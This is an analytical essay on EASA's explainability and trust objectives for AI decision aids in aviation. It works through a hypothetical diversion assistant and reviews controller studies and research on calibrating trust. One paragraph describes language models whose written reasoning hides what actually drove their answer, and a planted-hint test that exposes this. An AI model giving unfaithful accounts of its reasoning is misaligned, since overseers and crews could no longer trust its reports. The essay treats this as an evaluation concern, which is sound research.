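> Eastport is 130 nautical miles and 26 min away. It offers the earliest landing with a safe runway margin, with 1,300 m to spare on a dry runway. Northfield is 8 min closer, but its runway is wet, with 150 m to spare, and a thunderstorm should arrive at about the same time as you. The weather report is 25 min old. Southam is 16 min further than Eastport and no safer. It has a maintenance base, but cost is not a factor in this ranking. Landing distances assume reverse thrust from one engine. Northfield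 may be worth considering if the tower reports a dry runway and no storm, or if you must land at once.

The short version omits Southam, which matters little because a crew in a hurry is unlikely to choose the furthest airport. Omitting the age of the weather report is riskier, since old weather is one of the most likely reasons for a wrong recommendation. "Report 25 min old" would add only four words, but other facts are about as important to include, and a display with all of them would not suit a crew with ten seconds. EASA acknowledges this trade-off but offers no way to measure the mental effort or find the right balance. The controllers who watched Falcon had the same difficulty. They valued its complete plans but found them "a lot to interpret", as Procter and colleagues report.

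Objective EXP-14 says that users should be able to adjust how detailed explanations are where the system offers customisation. EASA describes three arrangements: the designer sets a default, users choose a setting in advance, or the system adapts to the situation within limits fixed by the design. An applicant who offers no customisation therefore seems to have nothing to show under EXP-14.

Customising explanations is awkward when two pilots of unequal experience share a cockpit. EASA expects novices to need more detail than experienced users, so a captain with 12,000 flying hours might get a short explanation and a new first officer a long one. But then only the first officer would know that Northfield's weather is 25 minutes old. EASA says in its guidance on sources that both pilots must work from the same data. A sensible compromise would be to show both pilots the same short explanation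 and let either open the rest.

It is also unclear which kind of experience counts, since a captain may know the aircraft very well but never have used the assistant. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) places pilots among the technically skilled users who want in-depth information specific to their field. EASA compares pilots with each other, not with the general public, so both views can be right. Experience may change which details a pilot wants more than how many. Theis and colleagues also cite evidence that causal information can make people who already know a field less confident and less accurate, so more detail can do harm.

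### Before, during and after

Under Objective EXP-15, the applicant decides when each explanation becomes available, considering the urgency of the situation, the user's needs and the effect on the operation. Under EXP-16, the user should be able to request an explanation or more detail.

Part of the explanation can come before the flight. EASA uses "latent explainability" for what users learn about the system in training and later use to interpret its behaviour. A course on the diversion assistant could teach pilots that it puts runway margin ahead of small differences in flying time, ignores cost and covers only single failures. The cockpit display could then leave out most of the general reasoning and show mainly the facts of the current flight. This works only if pilots still remember the course when an engine fails, perhaps years later, and if the course matches the version of the model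 on board. EASA adds that pilots could learn in advance how their airline has customised the system.

Pilots may prefer to decide before an emergency whether to trust a system. In preliminary findings from *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, a study of what pilots want from decision support, pilots demanded guaranteed trustworthiness and refused to assess it during an emergency. This is a problem for EXP-12, which assumes that the user will use the explanation to assess the result. A pilot who is unwilling to judge the assistant in an emergency may still be willing to check whether a runway is wet, so it is probably best to show such facts on the display and explain during training why the system can be relied on.

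EASA wants information given in flight to come before any action that affects the operation. If a system can lower the landing gear, it should notify the crew first, because the extra drag changes the aircraft's performance. Advance notice also avoids startling them. If the effect on the operation is long-term, the information can come while the system acts, but the more immediate the effect, the stronger the case for giving the information beforehand.

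An explanation can come afterwards in four cases: when the situation is too urgent, the applicant has another good reason for the delay, the user asks for it, or the designer wants to reinforce trust and update the user's picture of the situation. Theis and colleagues similarly recommend communicating at less busy times in safety-critical work.

The diversion assistant only advises, so its timing depends on the crew's decision. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) treats choosing a diversion airport as a process that begins during normal flight. The assistant could keep the reachable airports and their limitations in view before anything fails, so that the crew already knows about Northfield's short runway when the engine stops. In *Beyond Recommendations*, 32 professional pilots tried different forms of support, and continuous support led to faster decisions when combined with recommendations.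 Once the crew has chosen Eastport, the assistant could report any change that weakens the reasons for going there.

Showing explanations only on request keeps the main display short. Kong and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which explanatory features supplement the working interface only when the user asks for them. But a crew that sees nothing wrong has no reason to ask, so any fact that could reverse the recommendation should appear without a request, if there is room for it.

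Some decisions must be made too quickly to explain beforehand. Suppose a Level 2A assistant is extending the flaps for landing when a gust pushes the speed towards the limit for the next flap setting. The assistant has to stop extending them within a second. The flap position affects the aircraft's performance, which is a reason to tell the crew first, but there is no time. EASA allows the explanation to come later and states that the user does not need one in real time in a time-critical situation. Elsewhere, however, it asks for concise explanations in such situations.

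The two passages are consistent if the first applies when the system has already acted and the second when the crew still has to decide, though EASA does not draw this distinction. In the flap case, the crew can wait for the reason but needs to know the actual flap position at once, because they may be flying at a speed chosen for a different position. Training can cover the general rule that the assistant stops the flaps near a speed limit, the status display can show where they stopped, and a short message can give the reason once the speed is back under control.

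### When the system may be out of its depth

A clear explanation can accompany a poor recommendation, so EASA also wants the system to monitor whether it is working within its operational design domain, the conditions in which its machine-learning part is specified to perform. Objectives EXP-04 to EXP-07 belong to development explainability, but their outputs can reach the end user.

| Objective | What the system should do | Possible case in the diversion assistant |
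|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Indicate the confidence in an output, based on measurements or quantified uncertainty | A confidence value for Eastport |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs are within the operational design domain | A hydraulic failure follows the engine failure, but the domain covers only single failures |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs are within the specified performance boundaries | The recommended airport is beyond the range of the remaining fuel |
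| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence meets the specified level | The value for Eastport falls below the minimum |

EXP-05 covers both the range and the distribution of the inputs. An aircraft's weight and the crosswind may each be within the specified range even though the training data contain hardly any heavy aircraft in strong crosswinds. Checking each value separately would miss this problem, but a check on the distribution should show that the combination is rare and that the model's performance there is less certain.

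EASA requires the applicant to include the results of this monitoring in the recorded data, but not to show all of them to the crew. Explanations should include confidence "as needed". Under Objective EXP-19, however, users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions early enough to take corrective action. Under EXP-18, their training and instructions should include procedures for the monitors' possible outputs. After the hydraulic failure, the display might read "No recommendation: two failures. Use the diversion checklist." This message both alerts the crew and explains the problem, and they can act on it because they have learnt the procedure. Leaving "Eastport" on the screen with a small warning beside it would be less safe, since a busy crew might read only the name.

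Confidence is harder to present. "Eastport, 70 per cent" could mean that the model is right in 70 per cent of similar cases, or that 70 per cent of expert pilots would choose Eastport. Theis and colleagues cite recent work in which most people struggled with uncertain information, but they also found that indicators of reliability can help people accept a system's results.

A low value can also have different causes, which call for different responses. If Eastport and Northfield are almost equally good, the crew can safely choose either. If the situation is unlike anything in the training data, they should disregard the ranking. Messages such as "Eastport and Northfield almost equal" and "unfamiliar conditions, do not use" would be more useful than a percentage. The objectives don't require the applicant to distinguish these cases, although the input monitor should detect some unfamiliar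 situations.

The monitors' reliability depends on how well the operational design domain is described. Werner (2026) points out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives for the domain but has no regulatory guidance on the tools and methods for meeting them. If the designers forgot about volcanic ash and gave the assistant no data on it, the input monitor would report normal conditions at an airport under an ash cloud.

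### Choices left to the designer

EASA provides no anticipated means of compliance for EXP-10, EXP-18 or EXP-19, so the applicant has to work out how to show which outputs need explaining, what the procedures should cover and how early a warning must come. For EXP-12, EASA lists six contents but does not specify a minimum set. The guidance on detail and timing lists the factors to consider but gives no reading times, length limits or confidence thresholds.

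Two manufacturers could therefore build very different displays for the same diversion model. One might show only the short explanation and require a button press for the rest, while the other showed the full version as soon as the engine failed. Both could argue that they had considered the situation and the user's needs. Some freedom makes sense, because a maintenance engineer with an hour and a pilot with ten seconds need different explanations. EASA also describes the underlying explanation methods as a key area of current research and expects better practices to emerge. Until then, an applicant would do well to agree on basic assumptions with EASA early in a project, especially how much time the crew will have and which facts they must see without asking.

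## Whether explanations are true to the model and help the user

The diversion assistant's message about Eastport could be clear, short and on time, and still be false. EASA addresses this in one sentence, Objective EXP-17, under which the applicant should ensure that the specified explanation is valid for each output relevant to the user's tasks. Issue 02 contains no anticipated means of compliance for this objective. EASA lists validity among five attributes meant to make explainability measurable, but doesn't define it.

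An explanation could be "valid" in at least two senses. It could give the system's real reasons, or it could meet users' needs, since engineers also use "validation" for checking that a product is what its users need. EASA sums up this second sense elsewhere in Issue 02 as "Did we build the right item?" The first reading seems more likely, because Objective EXP-12 already covers whether users can judge a result from its explanation. An applicant who adopted the second reading could collect plenty of evidence about pilots without collecting any about the model.

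### Faithful, plausible and useful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, plausible if it convinces the user, and useful if it leads to a better decision. Any one of these properties can occur without the others. Suppose that crews in the training data chose Eastport so often that the model now favours it whatever the state of its runway. The assistant might display any of these messages:

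- "Eastport: unit 212 at 0.93, unit 87 at 0.71." This is faithful, since it reports real values from inside the network. No pilot would find it convincing or be able to use it.
- "Eastport has the better instrument approach." This is plausible, because pilots do choose airports for that reason. But the model has no data on approaches, and both airports have the same type, so the message is neither faithful nor useful.
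- "Northfield runway closed." The model took no account of closures, and the crew doesn't believe the message, having just heard the tower clear another aircraft to land there. They call the tower to check, and learn that the thunderstorm has arrived early. The message has improved their decision by accident.

The last case is pure luck, but it matters for certification because a manufacturer can't prove an explanation faithful by showing that pilots liked it, or even that they decided well with it. Kong and colleagues similarly distinguish between the explainability of a model, the explanation and the interface that presents it. They judge explainability by technical measures such as the accuracy, completeness and robustness of the explanations. They give the user more weight when judging the explanation, and the most when judging the interface.

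An explanation that is not faithful to the model can mislead a crew on later flights, even if the facts on the display are correct and the advice is good. A crew that has often read "long dry runway" beside the name Eastport will expect the assistant to recommend somewhere else when that runway floods. This model would still recommend Eastport, and the earlier explanations would have given the crew a wrong idea of when to rely on it.

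### How the methods work and how to test them

EASA names several methods for explaining a single output, especially saliency maps and local approximation. It cites *CoDANN II*, its 2021 study with the company Daedalean, and calls the list illustrative because the methods mainly suit networks that process images. Applicants can also consult the specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which documents approaches for AI systems in general.

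One simple kind of saliency map shows, for each pixel, how much the network's output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. For a network that detects other aircraft in camera images, the map might highlight the wings and fuselage of an airliner. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the network has learnt what an aircraft is, because an airliner against a clear sky is the most striking thing in the picture, and a program that only traced edges would produce a similar map.

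Engineers can check for this by replacing the network's learnt weights with random numbers, which destroys its ability to recognise anything, and drawing the map again. If the airliner is still highlighted, the map can't have been showing what the network had learnt. EASA cites 2018 work showing that some explanation methods give information about the data rather than the model.

Passing this test is a bare minimum, because it shows only that the map depends on the weights. To check whether the map marks the right pixels, an engineer can blank out the ones it marks as most important and compare the effect with blanking out the same number at random. If the network's confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.30 in the first case but only to 0.90 in the second, the marked pixels probably mattered. However, an airliner with a grey hole in it resembles nothing in the training data, so some of the fall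 may occur because the picture is strange. Filling the hole with sky makes the picture more natural, but then the result depends partly on the filling.

Local approximation uses a simple model to imitate a complex one for cases close to the one being explained. This is often possible even when the complex model can't be described simply as a whole. The best-known version, LIME, creates many variations of the case, runs each through the original model, and fits a linear formula to the results using only a few of the inputs. The weights in the formula serve as the explanation. LIME needs no access to the inside of the original model, which makes it attractive to a manufacturer that has bought its model from a supplier.

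The aim is to find the simple model *g* that minimises L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *f* is the original model, L measures how badly *g* imitates *f*, and Ω penalises the complexity of *g*. The function π weights each variation by how close it is to the case being explained. A designer therefore has to trade off how accurate the imitation is, how wide a range of cases it covers, and how easy it is to understand.

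The width of that range can change the explanation. Suppose the assistant's score for an airport rises steeply as spare runway increases to 300 metres, then stays level, and Eastport has 1,300 metres to spare. If LIME tries only values between 1,200 and 1,400 metres, the score never changes, and spare runway does not appear among the reasons. If it tries values from 0 to 2,600 metres, the range includes the steep rise, and spare runway appears as a point in Eastport's favour. Each formula is a fair summary of its own range. The wider one would probably help the crew more, because they are comparing Eastport with Northfield, which has only 150 metres to spare.

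An engineer can test the formula on new variations and repeat the procedure to see whether it gives the same reasons. Neither check shows how wide the range of variations should be. EASA and Daedalean call that choice delicate and note that it depends on the input. For EXP-17, an applicant would at least have to state the range and justify it by the comparison the user is making.

The other methods on EASA's list are better suited to engineers looking for faults. Pictures of a network's filters, the small patterns it responds to, can reveal too little training. But clean-looking filters don't show that the training was sufficient, and EASA and Daedalean warn that they can create a false sense of trust. Images generated to activate one part of a network vary with the settings used to make them, and researchers tend to publish the easiest ones to interpret.

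All these methods produce an explanation in a separate step, after the result. A model that people can read directly, like the IF–THEN rules for emergency landings, doesn't need that step. Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork*, note that such models can provide more faithful explanations. EASA and Daedalean leave readable models out of their discussion because they assume such models could not perform well enough in the applications considered. An applicant would do well to check that assumption for its own system, because a readable model that performs well enough would remove most of the difficulty with EXP-17.

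A middle way is to display the steps the software actually takes. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an agent that chooses from a ranked library of strategies for keeping aircraft apart. Its display links each conflict to its classification, the strategy chosen and the resulting change of plan, and controllers can replay the process step by step. They see a record of the decision itself, not an explanation from a second model that might imitate the first one badly.

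A language model's written reasoning is not such a record, though it looks like one. EASA mentions conversational interfaces as a way to support users at Level 2, and a language model could easily write a fluent explanation of why Eastport is the best choice. The model generates that explanation in the same way as any other text, and its choice may depend on something the explanation leaves out. One test is to plant a hint in the input, such as a note that the captain likes Eastport. If the recommendation then switches to Eastport but the reasoning mentions only runways and weather, the reasoning is unfaithful. Language models have failed tests of this kind. Another test is to change a step in the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Fluent text is a particular worry in a cockpit because it will sound plausible whether or not it is faithful.

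### Experiments with air traffic controllers

Two European research projects, MAHALO and ARTIMATION, compared displays with more and less explanation. Both dealt with conflicts, in which aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. Neither project found that more explanation helped controllers overall.

The MAHALO researchers started from the idea that advice can be familiar or strange to a controller, who may or may not understand it. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* uses the term "peculiar AI" for strange advice that the controller understands and "stupid AI" for strange advice that the controller doesn't understand. The researchers expected explanations to be most valuable when the system's solution differed from the controller's own.

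Westin, Borst and colleagues tested this in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, and analysed data from 32 of them. These controllers averaged about 19 years' experience. An automated agent ran a simulated high-altitude sector and advised a turn whenever two aircraft were in conflict. The controller could accept the advice or change it. Some of the advice matched the controller's own habits, some matched the group's, and some came from a model optimised without regard to either.

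The simplest display showed only the advised heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the third also added text that included the intended separation between the aircraft. Each controller completed 18 runs, covering every combination of advice and display in two traffic scenarios. The researchers recorded acceptance, agreement, understanding, similarity to the controller's own solution, workload, response time, and how much the controller changed the planned separation.

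The amount of explanation had no significant main effect on any of these measures, though responses tended to be less favourable with more explanation. The one significant interaction was in an Italian scenario, where more explanation raised agreement with the group's advice but lowered agreement with the personal and optimised advice (p = .011). Westin and colleagues give no standardised effect size, but their figures imply a partial eta squared of about 0.17, which researchers usually call large. However, one significant result in 16 tests of the same kind is roughly what chance would produce.

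The type of advice mattered far more, affecting agreement in three of the four scenarios. The published figures imply partial eta squared values between 0.34 and 0.61. No type was consistently the best. Controllers agreed most with the optimised advice in one Italian scenario and least with it in one of the Swedish ones.

Westin and colleagues suggest that the fuller displays gave controllers more to object to, because controllers could see the separation that the advice aimed for and compare it with their own preference. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, the median change to the separation was zero among the nine controllers whose habits were closer to the optimised advice and 2.57 nautical miles among the nine whose habits were further from it. This result is tentative, because the researchers formed the groups after noticing a pattern in the preliminary session and made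 many such comparisons.

They sensibly conclude that explanations should help people decide whether a solution fits the situation, and that greater understanding need not mean greater acceptance. If an explanation reveals that advice is poor or unsuitable, acceptance ought to fall. By that standard, we can't tell from an average acceptance rating whether the explanations worked, because a rise for some controllers can cancel out a fall for others.

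Understanding is a better measure, but the experiment left little room for it to improve. In one Swedish scenario, the middle half of the ratings for personal advice lay between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale even with the plainest display. Experienced controllers hardly need a paragraph of text to see why someone would turn one of two converging aircraft. The controllers also rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they could predict what the agent would do next.

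MAHALO did not test faithfulness either. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each controller, so they constructed the personal advice from patterns in that controller's earlier solutions. Because no trained model produced this advice, the displayed explanations could not be checked against a model's reasoning.

Hurter, Degas and colleagues report on ARTIMATION in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*. Their main text describes 11 experts, mostly instructors and former controllers, and 10 students near the end of their training (the abstract reverses these numbers). The software was a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions over many rounds of selection and variation. It did not learn from data, so the results apply more to explanations of computer advice in general than to machine learning.

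Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic leading to a conflict, studied the proposed solution for 30 to 60 seconds, and then drew their own solution. The plain display showed only the proposed solution and the instructions to give each aircraft. A heat map added green and red areas to show which of the routes the algorithm had explored were safe. A storyboard showed the solution as a sequence of pictures, with an alternative and the latest point at which the controller could act.

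Participants understood the advice better with the plain display than with the storyboard (p = .030), and found the plain display more acceptable than the heat map (p = .033) or the storyboard (p < .001). On a five-point scale, the experts' average understanding was 4.0 with the plain display, 3.5 with the heat map and 3.2 with the storyboard, but these differences were not significant. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays. All 11 experts and six of the ten students preferred the plain display, while three students preferred the heat map and one the storyboard.

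The researchers also used brain recordings to calculate an index of approach and withdrawal, which they treat as a sign of acceptance. The index was highest for the heat map among students and for the storyboard among experts, but none of these differences was significant. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the experts may have said they preferred the plain display partly because it was closest to the tools they already knew.

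The heat map shows that an explanation can be faithful without being useful. It came from the routes the algorithm had explored, but the experts wanted the solution they could read fastest. Some participants also worried that the coloured areas would hide other information on the radar. Yet professional controllers said they would need to know more about how the algorithm worked before they could trust it. People may want an explanation and still prefer to work without one, so asking them what they want is a poor way to choose a display.

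A less formal study gives more support to explanations. Procter and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while they watched Falcon and a second agent, Hawk, control simulated traffic. Hawk had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one behind it was catching up. The controllers could see this on the display, and judged Hawk too cautious because the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which closes the gap by one nautical mile every five minutes. The display let them find a specific fault in the agent's reasoning. Without a comparison group, though, the sessions don't show how often controllers would have found the fault without the display.

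There is less evidence about pilots. *Beyond Recommendations* compared forms of decision support but did not test the same advice with and without reasons. For aircraft maintenance, Cabour and colleagues offer a method for working out which explanations people need, but they explicitly leave out how those explanations affect users.

### Why explanations might make operations safer

Besides making AI systems easier to work with, explanations should in EASA's view help to keep users from losing trust in them. Others go further. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* presents visualisations of an agent's priorities as enhancing trust in it, but leaves validation in more realistic traffic to future work. More trust would not in itself make anything safer, and EASA acknowledges that an explanation that warns of a malfunction won't increase it. An argument for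 safety needs something like these premises:

1. The explanation gives the system's real reasons.
2. The user can take it in while doing the job.
3. Knowing the reasons helps the user to tell good results from bad ones.
4. The user acts on that judgement.
5. The benefit outweighs the cost in time and attention.

Whether an explanation gives the real reasons is a question about the software. Tests such as randomising the model's weights can partly answer it, and simulator trials cannot replace them, however many controllers take part. This premise is probably the easiest to establish, provided that the designer builds the explanation from the steps the system actually takes.

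The experiments provide mixed evidence that users can take in explanations while they work. MAHALO's controllers reported good understanding, but the conflicts were simple. In ARTIMATION, participants had at least half a minute for a single conflict and no other traffic to manage, yet several thought the richer displays would take too long in real operations. A controller with a busy sector or a crew with a failed engine would have less time.

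The third premise matters most for safety, but the controlled experiments barely test it. Neither project could show whether explanations help people catch unsafe advice, because neither deliberately included any. MAHALO's controllers may have used the displays to spot a separation they disliked, but a separation of 10 nautical miles is not an error just because a controller prefers seven. The controllers who watched Hawk did identify what they regarded as a mistake. Repeating this in an experiment with known errors, with and without the explanation, would be more useful than collecting more acceptance ratings.

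MAHALO's controllers often adjusted advice before accepting it, which is some evidence that people act on what they learn. But in ARTIMATION, some participants, mostly students, said that a proposal different from their own made them doubt their solution. This doubt helps if their solution was wrong, but it could be dangerous if the software's proposal was wrong.

The drawbacks of explanations are as uncertain as their benefits. Participants in ARTIMATION feared that they would have more work and might fixate on the display, but they gave these opinions after a short trial. MAHALO found no significant effect of explanations on workload, and nobody has shown that explanations make controllers' work more dangerous.

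Fuller explanations may be better suited to training. ARTIMATION's participants suggested that trainees could study an algorithm with the richer displays and then use plainer ones at work. Similarly, the step-by-step views in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* are meant for review after a session, when instructors and controllers can compare the agent's choices with expert judgement. Studying explanations outside live operations removes time pressure and adds to what EASA calls latent explainability, but neither project measured whether this approach works. It would also make faithfulness more important, because a pilot who learnt a false account of the system in training could misjudge it on every later flight.

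## Trust, reliance and calibration

MAHALO and ARTIMATION relied heavily on ratings of acceptance and trust, which can rise for good or bad reasons. Higher acceptance is an improvement if controllers accept more advice because more of it is right, but if they accept more of all advice, right or wrong, they have only become easier to mislead. Human-factors researchers have terms for this difference, and EASA uses some of them.

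### An attitude and a behaviour

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of the research, defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. A captain trusts the diversion assistant by thinking well of it and relies on it by flying to Eastport on its recommendation. Trustworthiness is a property of the assistant and depends on how well it does its job.

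Trust doesn't fully determine reliance. A captain with no time to consult the assistant can't rely on it, however much they trust it, and an overloaded captain may follow advice that seems doubtful. Self-confidence also affects reliance. According to Lee and See, operators tend to keep manual control when they are confident in themselves and distrust the automation. In one study they cite, errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one.

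Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capability and distrust falls short of it. But a match on average is not enough. If an assistant is right in 95 per cent of diversions in clear weather but only 60 per cent in thunderstorms, a crew that trusts it equally in both will trust it too little in clear weather or too much in thunderstorms. Lee and See call this poor resolution, because a large change in capability produces little change in trust. They also want trust to be specific to the function in use and the conditions of the moment. For certification, comparing reliability with reliance is more practical than comparing it with trust, because an observer can record a crew's actions but not its feelings.

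Users can calibrate their trust only if they can see how capable the system is. Lee and See therefore distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs well, from "trustable" automation, which helps people judge when to rely on it. They suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better because people can understand it, which is another argument for readable models.

### Too much reliance and too little

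In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named the two ways in which reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or under-use of automation. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without proper regard for the effect on people's performance. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

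As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Their example of disuse is that operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley explain that designers often overlook how rare the dangerous condition is. If a condition occurs on one flight in 10,000, and an alarm always detects it but also sounds on 1 per cent of the other flights, crews will hear about 100 false alarms for every real one. Their low trust in the alarm would be well calibrated, yet ignoring it could still cause an accident. Calibration alone therefore doesn't determine what people should do, because the consequences of each mistake also matter.

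*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) observes that people generally start by assuming that automation is perfect and lose trust quickly when it makes a mistake. The paper discusses a system on the F-16 fighter that takes control to stop the aircraft from hitting the ground. The system contains no machine learning and has saved 13 pilots, but one pilot told researchers that a single mistake would probably make pilots turn it off. To avoid needless interventions, it acts only after a human pilot would have manoeuvred.

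Some people in aviation are wary of AI before they have used it. In an EASA survey, about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one AI scenario. These answers reflect attitudes to hypothetical scenarios and may be a poor guide to how people would behave with a working system.

### What EASA wants trust to achieve

In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA warns that operators may "over-trust or under-trust" the outputs of AI systems. In a longer note on trust in Issue 02, EASA treats explanation as one of several contributors to trust. Others include the user's beliefs and past experience, the maturity of the system, a run of good outcomes, and whether the system decides as the user expects. Poor interaction can damage trust so badly that the user turns the system off.

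Research supports this caution, as Theis and colleagues describe the evidence on whether explainability affects trust as inconclusive. They also found that information about a system's limitations and potential failures can increase trust. This is compatible with EASA's remark that a malfunction warning won't increase trust. For example, a crew that learns in training that the assistant can't handle double failures may trust it more in general, but should still trust it less when a second failure occurs.

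EASA is less clear about whether it wants more trust or better calibrated trust. In several passages it favours more trust. EASA wants explanations partly because users might otherwise lose trust or never develop it. It allows the system to explain an action afterwards to "reinforce trust", and says that a distrustful user might want more detail to build trust and accept the decision. EASA does not consider in these passages that the distrust might be justified. Elsewhere it favours calibration. Under Objective EXP-12, users should be able to judge whether a result is appropriate, and the warnings under EXP-19 ought to reduce reliance when conditions are unsafe.

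Objective ET-02, in the ethics part of Issue 02, is that the system should bear "no risk of creating overreliance". EASA defines over-reliance as excessive reliance, dependence or trust. It considers reliance acceptable if the user can still oversee the system, and wants tests to verify this.

Taken literally, the objective is too strict, because people may come to rely too much on almost anything that is usually right. EASA acknowledges in an annex that over-reliance may occur in operation, and says that organisations should monitor it and prevent it through training. The objective is also too lenient in one respect, because a pilot may be able to check a recommendation against the weather report and still not do it.

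Waller's slides show that EASA plans to move over-reliance from the ethics objectives to human factors. That seems a better place for it, since designers can influence over-reliance through displays and observe it in simulator trials. Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", but none of the objectives from EXP-10 to EXP-19 in Issue 02 requires the applicant to measure whether users rely on the system more when it is right than when it is wrong.

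### A thousand recommendations

An adviser makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. Users accept 882 of the right ones and 80 of the 100 wrong ones. After the manufacturer adds explanations, users accept 891 right recommendations and 90 wrong ones in another 1,000 cases with the same number of errors.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations accepted | 96.2% | 98.1% |
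| Right recommendations accepted | 98% | 99% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Gap between those two rates | 18 points | 9 points |
| Correct responses (right advice accepted or wrong advice rejected) | 902 | 901 |
| Rejections that were justified | 20 of 38 (53%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.21 | 1.04 |

With explanations, users accept more recommendations but are no better at telling right advice from wrong. They reject half as many recommendations as users without explanations, and the same proportion of those rejections is justified. In both groups, users' judgement adds very little. Someone who accepted every recommendation would respond correctly 900 times, compared with 902 for users without explanations and 901 for users with them.

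The last row of the table gives d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well users tell right recommendations from wrong ones, separate from their general readiness to accept. The formula is d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*), where *H* is the share of right recommendations that users accept and *F* is the share of wrong ones they accept. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero would mean that users accepted right and wrong recommendations at the same rate. Without explanations, d′ is 2.054 − 0.842 = 1.21, and with them it is 2.326 − 1.282 = 1.04. With only 100 wrong recommendations in each condition, a fall of this size could easily be due to chance, so the safe conclusion is that explanations did not help users tell right from wrong recommendations.

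The explanations have in effect replaced nine needless rejections with ten accepted errors. This makes the overall result worse if accepting wrong advice is at least as harmful as rejecting right advice. In a diversion, accepting wrong advice is often much more harmful. The crew might lose some time by rejecting Eastport, but they could lose the aircraft by accepting an airport with too short a runway.

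A questionnaire would probably miss this. Agreement with statements such as "I trust this system", "I would follow its advice" and "the explanation was helpful" tends to go with acceptance, which has gone up, and doesn't depend on whether the advice was right. Measures of general attitudes can be even more misleading. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for low scorers.

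To calculate the useful measures, researchers need enough wrong recommendations and must know which ones they are. If an adviser is right nine times out of ten, a simulator session with 20 recommendations will contain two errors on average, and about one session in eight will contain none. Researchers can plant more errors, but participants then work with a worse adviser than the real one and may become suspicious. Testing many participants with a few errors each avoids this but costs more.

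The share of wrong recommendations that users accept also matters for the safety assessment. Pilots who treated the Collins altitude adviser like the one in this example would catch only 10 to 20 per cent of its errors.

### Less detail for users who trust the system

Under Objective EXP-13, the amount of detail in an explanation depends partly on "the general trust given to the system". EASA explains that users who trust the system might accept fewer details.

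There is a reasonable case for giving less detail as trust grows. Reading detail takes attention, and a pilot who has seen the assistant perform well on many flights has less need to read its reasons every time. Lee and See argue that trust is useful because nobody can fully understand a complex system. More detail can also encourage over-reliance. In a study they cite, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. Trust is also only one of several factors in EXP-13.

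The main objection is that the people who trust the system most are probably the least likely to check it and would have the least information to check it with. They may also never discover their mistake. In the example, users reject 38 recommendations when they get no explanations and 19 when they do. If they assume that every rejected recommendation was wrong and every accepted one was right, the adviser's apparent error rate falls from 3.8 to 1.9 per cent, while the real rate stays at 10 per cent. They may then trust it more, ask for less detail and notice even fewer errors. Lee and See describe a similar cycle, in which greater trust makes people monitor less vigilantly, which leads to still greater trust. An error with obvious consequences would break the cycle, but only after it had done harm.

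Adjusting the detail automatically would be even riskier. The software would have to estimate trust from something observable, most likely acceptance. In the example, acceptance rose from 96.2 to 98.1 per cent, so the software would start removing detail just as users were letting more errors through.

The word "general" is part of the problem, because an assistant that deserves a crew's trust in most conditions may not deserve it in a thunderstorm. When a crew trusts the assistant, it would be better to shorten only the background reasoning in its explanations and keep every fact that might reverse the recommendation. EXP-13 includes the situation among its factors, so it allows this approach but doesn't require it.

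### When a confidence value helps

A confidence value, which the applicant specifies under Objective EXP-04, could show users how reliable the system is in the case at hand. The value needs to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 70 per cent of recommendations displayed with 70 per cent confidence turn out to be right. Checking calibration requires many cases, so it cannot be done on a single flight.

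A calibrated value can still be useless for deciding which recommendations to reject. If the adviser in the example displayed 90 per cent beside all 1,000 recommendations, it would be calibrated, but users could not tell which 100 were wrong. The value also has to separate good cases from doubtful ones. Suppose it is 97 per cent in 800 cases, of which 776 are right, and 62 per cent in the other 200, of which 124 are right. The values are still calibrated and 900 recommendations are still right, but 76 of the 100 errors are now among the 200 cases marked 62 per cent.

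Users shouldn't simply reject those 200 recommendations, because they would lose 124 right ones to avoid 76 wrong ones. A low value is a reason to check, perhaps by calling the tower or comparing the landing distances, but checking helps only if users then decide correctly in more than 62 per cent of these cases. If they were right in 75 per cent, or 150 of the 200, the total number of correct decisions would rise from 900 to 926. If they had no time and no other information, the value would not help them decide.

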